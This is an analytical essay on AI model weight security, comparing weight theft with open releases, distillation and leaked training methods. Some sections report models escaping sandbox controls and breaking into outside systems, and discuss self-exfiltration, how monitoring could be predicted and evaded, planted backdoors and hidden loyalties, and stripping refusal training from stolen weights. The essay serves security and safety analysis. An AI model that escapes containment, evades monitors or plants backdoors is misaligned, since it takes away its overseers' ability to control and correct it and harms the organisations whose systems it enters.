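The dispute between xAI and OpenAI is closer to ordinary job changes. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in September 2025 after eight of its employees left for OpenAI around the same time, alleging that OpenAI had induced staff to take confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to the Daily Journal, she noted that two engineers had transferred source code to their personal devices, but found no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do so.

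xAI then narrowed its complaint to one of the two, Xuechen Li, and a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. It claimed that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training methods and wanted to know how xAI had trained Grok 4. Lin dismissed the suit again on June 15, this time without permission to amend it. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about past work and would otherwise risk liability whenever they did so. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired any xAI secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and Li denies wrongdoing.

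The case does not show that OpenAI received any such know-how, although OpenAI had the computing power, data and staff to apply a better training method almost at once. The documented transfers put source code on two engineers' devices, and xAI never plausibly alleged that the code then reached OpenAI.

Under a California precedent that Mondaq describes, possessing a trade secret without using it is not misappropriation. Use is hard to prove when the secret is a training method, because outsiders can rarely tell from a finished model which method its developer used. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* notes that the court in xAI's case against OpenAI never reached the question of how xAI could have shown that OpenAI used such a secret. The law therefore probably deters people from copying files more than from using what they remember.

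### How quickly methods spread

An idea can spread within months once a released model shows that it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Anyone could see that long reasoning improved the answers, so DeepSeek could learn from o1's success without knowing how it was trained. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. However, US agencies accuse DeepSeek of having also trained on American models' outputs, so the episode isn't a clean measure of how fast a method spreads.

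Other ideas take years to become useful even after publication. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, but it became widely known only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. For most of that time, any company could read the paper, but few had a language model good enough to benefit much from the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an adversary who had learned it before it became public would have gained an advantage that grew with every later model, but this history suggests a smaller advantage.

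### Methods and computing power

According to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Better methods therefore made the same amount of computing power about three times as effective each year. The computing power used to train frontier models also grew about fivefold a year. Together these give a fifteenfold annual increase in effective compute, the computing power that older methods would have needed for the same result. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for about 41% of that growth and more computing power for 59%.

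The calculation shows that methods matter a great deal. It doesn't isolate the effect of secret methods, because the threefold gain includes published techniques, which give no developer a lead over its rivals.

Suppose a rival is a year behind the leading developer in methods and has a tenth of its computing power. If the lag in methods makes the rival's computing power a third as effective, its effective compute is one-thirtieth of the leader's. If each side's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the rival will reach the leader's present level in about 15 months. Stealing all the leader's methods would shorten that to about 10 months, because only the tenfold gap in computing power would remain. Stealing the weights would give the rival the leader's current model at once.

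Stolen weights can be used immediately, but stolen methods give a longer advantage because they can improve every model a company trains afterwards. A rival that steals only the weights is still about 15 months behind in any model it trains from scratch, while one that steals the methods stays about 10 months behind if it then improves them as fast as the leader does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights may be more valuable strategically than any single model. A group that cannot train models could still sell an insight to one that can.

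### What leaking know-how implies for weights

The argument that leaked know-how makes weight security pointless is weakest for criminals and other small groups, which cannot pay for a frontier training run. Even if every training recipe in the industry became public, such a group would still have to steal a closed model's weights or wait for someone else to publish a comparable model.

The inference is more plausible for insights that do not require a large training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use cheap methods of fine-tuning, prompting or connecting a model to tools to get more out of downloadable models. An open-weight model combined with a leaked technique might be a better substitute than either alone. The security measure in the earlier worked example breaks even at a lead of four months. If the lead is six months, leaked techniques would have to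 bring a downloaded model more than two months closer to the frontier to make the measure not worth its cost. As with distillation, published estimates of the lead already reflect any know-how that open-weight developers have picked up, so only techniques that reach attackers but not those developers would shorten it further.

If a developer gave up on weight security because its insights leak, those insights would leak faster. Someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the innovations behind it, which is one reason the report requires suitable weight security before any extra protection for insights. The weights are less likely to show how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed, so a thief would learn only part of the company's know-how from them. Since 38 of the 44 ways to steal insights also apply to weights, much of the money a company spends on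 guarding its weights also helps protect its research.

The report allows a developer to protect its weights and its insights at different levels. In the report's example, a company aims for the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its insights, because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. That combination would be reasonable for a company that fears theft by states but needs its researchers to talk freely, though it would have to accept that some methods will reach its rivals.

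Leaked know-how does lower the value of weight security against a state or a large company that can train its own models. In the example of the rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, leaked methods cut the lag from 15 months to 10. If the extra harm per month stays the same, preventing weight theft is then worth about a third less. Only a rival with as much computing power as the leader could close the whole gap using leaked methods, and it would still have to wait for its own training run to finish.

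## What stolen or altered weights give an attacker that nothing else does

Anyone who relies on open releases, distillation or leaked methods has to wait for a developer to make a model available or for a training run to finish. A thief can take a model as soon as it exists, even if its developer never means to release it, and can run it without the developer's filters. An attacker who can alter the weights can also change how the model behaves for everyone who depends on it, which open releases, distillation and leaked methods don't allow.

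### Models that outsiders cannot query

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also tightened security around their most capable models.

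Nobody outside the companies could have used those models without stealing them. No open-weight equivalent is known, and distillation requires querying the models, which the public cannot do. It is less clear how much a thief could have done with the weights. The statement credits researchers who were testing the models, while ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models themselves. A thief would gain less from the weights alone if the researchers contributed much of the work. Someone who wanted only these weaknesses would do better to steal the researchers' notes, which are far smaller. The weights would be more useful for finding weaknesses that the companies have missed.

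People who think weight security is futile can also point to this case. Two companies made the discoveries independently, and they warn in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, theft would only bring those discoveries forward. That would still matter, because both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, and an attack that would work on those systems in January of that year may fail by July.

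Developers hold back other strong models too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. On September 30, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra model at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

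Published estimates of the capability lead start from a model's release, so they leave out the time it spends inside the company before then. Suppose a developer finishes training a model two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it 93 days after release. A thief who copies the weights as soon as training ends is about five months ahead of anyone who waits for the open-weight model, not three. In the earlier worked example, the two extra months raise the security measure's benefit from about 6 units to about 10, which is more than its cost of 8.

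How much a thief gains from a secret model depends on what they want it for. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August risk report, Model 2 was only about a month ahead on the company's general capability index. On an internal test of finding the causes of research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and gave it few general skills. A thief who wanted an all-purpose assistant would gain little over Mythos 5, but one who wanted help with AI research would gain more.

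### The filters stay behind

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the company can offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research must apply.

Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic described the difference between the original Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a configuration applied while the model runs, separate from the weights. If the same is true of the 5.2 versions, a thief who copied the weights from a server running Fable would have roughly what an approved Mythos customer has. The refusal training would still be in the weights, but as Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, whoever steals a model can train that out.

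Anthropic's division between the two products therefore works only while nobody else has the weights. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that people could misuse Fable 5's capabilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards.

An attacker might also reach an unfiltered model without stealing its weights, by finding a jailbreak, lying on an application for Mythos, or getting hold of a privileged API key, as the contractors with access to Mythos Preview did. In May 2025, Anthropic considered jailbreaks a likelier route than theft by insiders, but jailbreaking seems to have become harder since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

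All these routes also go through Anthropic's service, so the company can close them. When access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on June 12, three days after their launch, because of a US export-control directive (Bike4Mind, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*), a stolen copy would have kept working.

### Speeding up AI research in secret

According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's filters also flagged requests about building cutting-edge AI, so a rival developer could not buy all the research help the model could give. A rival with the weights could get that help without restriction.

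Banerjee's short and admittedly hasty post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, calls this one of the better reasons for theft. He imagines that OpenAI has an internal model called GPT-8 that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it, run it privately and speed up its own research just as much, making it much easier to overtake the leader. He thinks an unreleased model that does not speed up research may be less valuable to steal.

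This kind of thief is better off using the weights privately. Selling access would draw attention to the theft, and Banerjee expects the original developer to offer lower prices because it has more processors and economies of scale. A thief who used the weights for research would need no customers, and outsiders would see only that the thief's own models were improving faster.

However, Google argues in its safety framework that the acceleration will come more from models joined to workflows than from weights alone. A thief who copies the weights does not get the workflow, which might include the software that lets a model start experiments, the tests that check its results, and the researchers who decide what to try next.

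Anthropic's results from 2026 give this view some support. In August, the company judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Model 2 scored 62.8%, well short of the 85% that Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. In September, the company described Mythos 5.1 as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". A model at that level mainly speeds up skilled people, so a thief without such people would gain much less from it than Anthropic does.

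That could change soon. In its November prospectus, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expects from future models. As models get closer to replacing researchers, a thief needs fewer researchers of its own. Anthropic says it is less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. A developer could therefore underestimate how valuable its weights are to a rival.

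The 12.5-point difference between Mythos 5 and Model 2 is evidence that the weights matter. If Anthropic tested both with the same tools, the improvement came from the model alone. The rivals with the most reason to steal a research model are AI developers, or states that work with them. They already have their own workflows and could use the stolen model in place of a weaker one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has good workflows but a mediocre model, and does research 1.2 times as fast as it would without AI. The stolen model raises this to 1.8. In six months, the rival makes 10.8 months of progress instead of 7.2, a gain of 3.6 months. A thief without those workflows might go from 1.0 to 1.3 and gain 1.8 months. In this example, lacking the workflows halves the gain from the theft but doesn't eliminate it. Google evidently agrees that such a theft would still be valuable,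 since it recommends SL4 for a model that could replace its research teams.

Stolen weights normally reveal only part of a developer's know-how, but Banerjee makes an exception for a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could ask it about them. A commenter on his post doubted that current models contain such material. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping its research documents out of the training data.

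### When the model is the thief

Banerjee's list of threats also includes self-exfiltration by a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on goals its developer did not intend. Good open-weight models do not prevent this. They would make an escape matter less only if equally capable models with the same dangerous tendencies were already running unsupervised.

Recent incidents show that models can carry out some of the steps. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, which nobody had told them to target. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other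 organisations' systems.

The Claude incidents are weaker evidence that a model would try to escape, because the test instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, though a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The incidents are more worrying as evidence about detection. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts after the fact, and that search missed some transcripts it should have covered. It later searched about 481 million and found no other cases as serious. thezvi points out that Anthropic had not noticed the open connections until events at OpenAI prompted a review, and he is not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it would catch a model copying itself.

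Anthropic has Claude models check samples of its internal traffic, and researchers then read around 50 of the most concerning transcripts a week. The company concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of what this monitoring misses.

Weight security is useful here because much of it works without anyone having to recognise a model's intentions. If a limit on outgoing data means that copying the weights takes 13 days, that is true whether a person or a model starts the transfer. The limit is less reliable if the model also writes or maintains the software that enforces it, so a developer would need to keep those controls out of the model's reach.

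A developer that contains its own model also reduces the total risk even if its rivals are careless, because two escaped models could each cause harm. Preventing theft helps less in that case, because a thief who already has one frontier model gains little from a second one like it.

### Backdoors and hidden loyalties

Karnofsky distinguished confidentiality from integrity in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Confidentiality means attackers cannot get a company's sensitive information, such as its weights, and integrity means they cannot interfere with the company's use of its own systems. An attacker could break a model's integrity by sabotaging it or by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The attacker could also give the model a secret loyalty, so that it serves some person or group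 while appearing to work normally.

An open-weight model is no substitute for being able to tamper with the model a target uses. A spy agency can't make a foreign ministry's AI system leak documents just by having a similar system of its own. The agency could publish a model with a backdoor and hope the ministry adopts it, but tampering with a model the ministry already uses wouldn't require the ministry to adopt anything new.

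Karnofsky uses this distinction to argue that a single company achieves more by protecting the integrity of its weights than by preventing their theft. He imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make their weights impossible to steal, a state can still steal from the other seven, so the world is hardly any safer. But if three of them prevent sabotage and the other seven don't, the world still has three models it can rely on.

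Securing only some companies helps much less against theft than against sabotage, even if most theft attempts fail. If a thief tries all ten companies, with a 30% chance of success at each, the chance of stealing at least one model is 97%. Perfect security at three companies lowers it only to 92%. If a saboteur instead attacks all ten and always succeeds at unprotected companies, securing those three raises the number of trustworthy models from zero to three.

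A company also benefits commercially if it can prove its model's integrity, because customers have a strong reason to prefer a model that nobody has tampered with. They gain little directly from knowing that nobody has stolen it. Karnofsky said he had been thinking about shifting emphasis from extreme confidentiality to extreme integrity. However, his argument against confidentiality assumes that the companies are equal, and it is much weaker if one has a clear lead.

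Many of the same measures protect against both theft and tampering, as Karnofsky acknowledged, but a limit on outgoing data does little against tampering, because the attacker doesn't need to send out anything large. To detect changes to the finished weights, a developer can compute a short fingerprint of them, called a hash, and check it whenever it loads the model. Changing even one number in the file would almost certainly change the hash. But if the attacker altered the training data beforehand, the finished weights would already contain the backdoor when the developer computed the hash. The developer therefore has to protect the whole training process, including the data and code.

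AI systems could also do the tampering. Karnofsky worries that a model doing AI research could plant backdoors or loyalties in its successors, and Anthropic lists code backdoors and poisoned training data among its risk pathways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. thezvi also guesses that this risk is low, though he does not find that obvious.

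Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised an argument for leaving models vulnerable to sabotage. Some people associated with the Center for AI Safety hope that the United States and China would hold back from a military AI race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its models. Karnofsky replied that both might race anyway, each afraid that the other was about to take the risk. The result would be a race with unreliable models.

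### What different attackers would gain

Criminals could use a stolen model for fraud or hacking without filters or account checks. Open-weight models are already good enough for many crimes, so criminals would gain most from abilities that those models lack, such as the complete takeovers that Kimi K3 could not achieve in the British and American tests. They could also sell the weights. Banerjee thinks a government might pay more than $100 million but doubts that a stolen model would often be worth that much, partly because open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. He does not extend this limited version of the futility argument to unreleased models that speed up research.

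Banerjee thinks less capable groups are very unlikely to steal weights unless AI makes hacking much easier. Because states are more dangerous, Banerjee is not worried about theft by these groups. That is a reason to give states priority, but a criminal group can still do serious harm with a stolen model, and stopping such groups costs much less than stopping states.

Ideological leakers might publish a model because they believe everyone should have it. They would gain nothing but could do more damage than other thieves, since every other attacker could then download the model and the developer would lose its capability lead over everyone at once. Banerjee doubts that a state would publish a stolen model, because revealing that it had stolen from an American developer would hurt it diplomatically.

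A rival company could hardly sell a stolen model openly, but it could privately distill it into a model of its own. Having the weights would remove most of the limits on distillation. The company could train on the stolen model's full output probabilities and unedited reasoning, and nobody could cut off its access. It could then sell the new model as its own, and customers would have trouble telling how it had learned so quickly.

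States have the widest range of uses for stolen weights, including mass surveillance, weapons development and faster AI research, and are the attackers most likely to have the hardware for all of them. According to *AI Security Priorities*, many expect model weights to become a source of geopolitical advantage, which would make them priority targets for intelligence services.

A model that copied itself would escape monitoring and its developer's power to retrain it or shut it down. Unlike the human attackers, it would have no use for another company's weights, so it would not turn to a rival whose weights were easier to steal.

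### What holds a thief back

Hardware limits some thieves much more than others. Someone who wants a few hundred answers from a model the size of Kimi K3 needs only 10 to 20 processors. A country that wanted thousands of copies to work on AI research would need a large data centre, as well as computing power for the experiments the copies proposed.

The thief also needs software to run the model efficiently and connect it to tools. A model built for one company's custom chips might take a lot of work to run on other chips. But Banerjee suspects that anyone who could steal the weights would probably have stolen many of the company's technical secrets too. Missing software is therefore more of an obstacle to a lone insider with a storage device than to an intelligence agency that has been inside the company's network for months.

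Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after another 69. A thief who needed three months to copy Fable 5 and get it running would have had a model that Anthropic had already replaced. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that security is worthwhile even if it only delays a state's theft, because the developer might have something better by the time the state succeeds. The delay matters less to someone building a weapon than to a rival in AI research, who needs the newest model. A model that is good enough to help build a weapon stays good enough after newer ones are released.

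Punishment can deter some thieves. Karnofsky pointed out that stealing a model without being caught is harder than just stealing it, and that governments could make the consequences of being caught as severe as they liked. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important of the projects they considered, which suggests they don't think existing deterrents are enough.

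Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase, which could help prove a theft. If a suspicious model appeared online, the developer could enter the phrase and check for that response. This works only if the developer can send requests to the stolen copy, so it would deter a thief who planned to publish or sell the model more than one who planned to use it in secret. Banerjee also thinks developers might tighten security so much after a theft that attackers would get only one chance, though he would not be surprised if they got many.

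### Theft and its substitutes compared

The table compares theft with its three substitutes. It leaves out tampering and self-exfiltration, which none of the substitutes can replace.

| Route | Capability gained | Delay | Computing power needed | Safeguards | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | A complete model, usually behind the best closed ones and further behind on some dangerous tasks | About two to eight months behind released closed models, longer for unreleased ones | Enough to run the model | Built-in refusals, which skilled users can often remove | None once people have copies |
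| Distillation | Some of the teacher's skills, mainly those the distiller targets | Starts when the distiller gets access, then takes weeks or months | Enough to train and run a capable student model | The teacher's filters block some answers, but its safeguards probably do not carry over | The developer can close accounts but cannot recall the answers |
| Leaked insights | Better or cheaper models of the recipient's own | Usually as long as a new training run | Often enough for frontier training, though some techniques need little | Whatever the recipient chooses to add | None once the recipient knows the method |
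| Stolen weights | The complete model, including one the developer never releases | Hours to weeks to copy it, plus time to set it up | Enough to run the model, and far more for large-scale research | Outer filters stay behind, and the thief can train away refusals | None, though the model becomes outdated |
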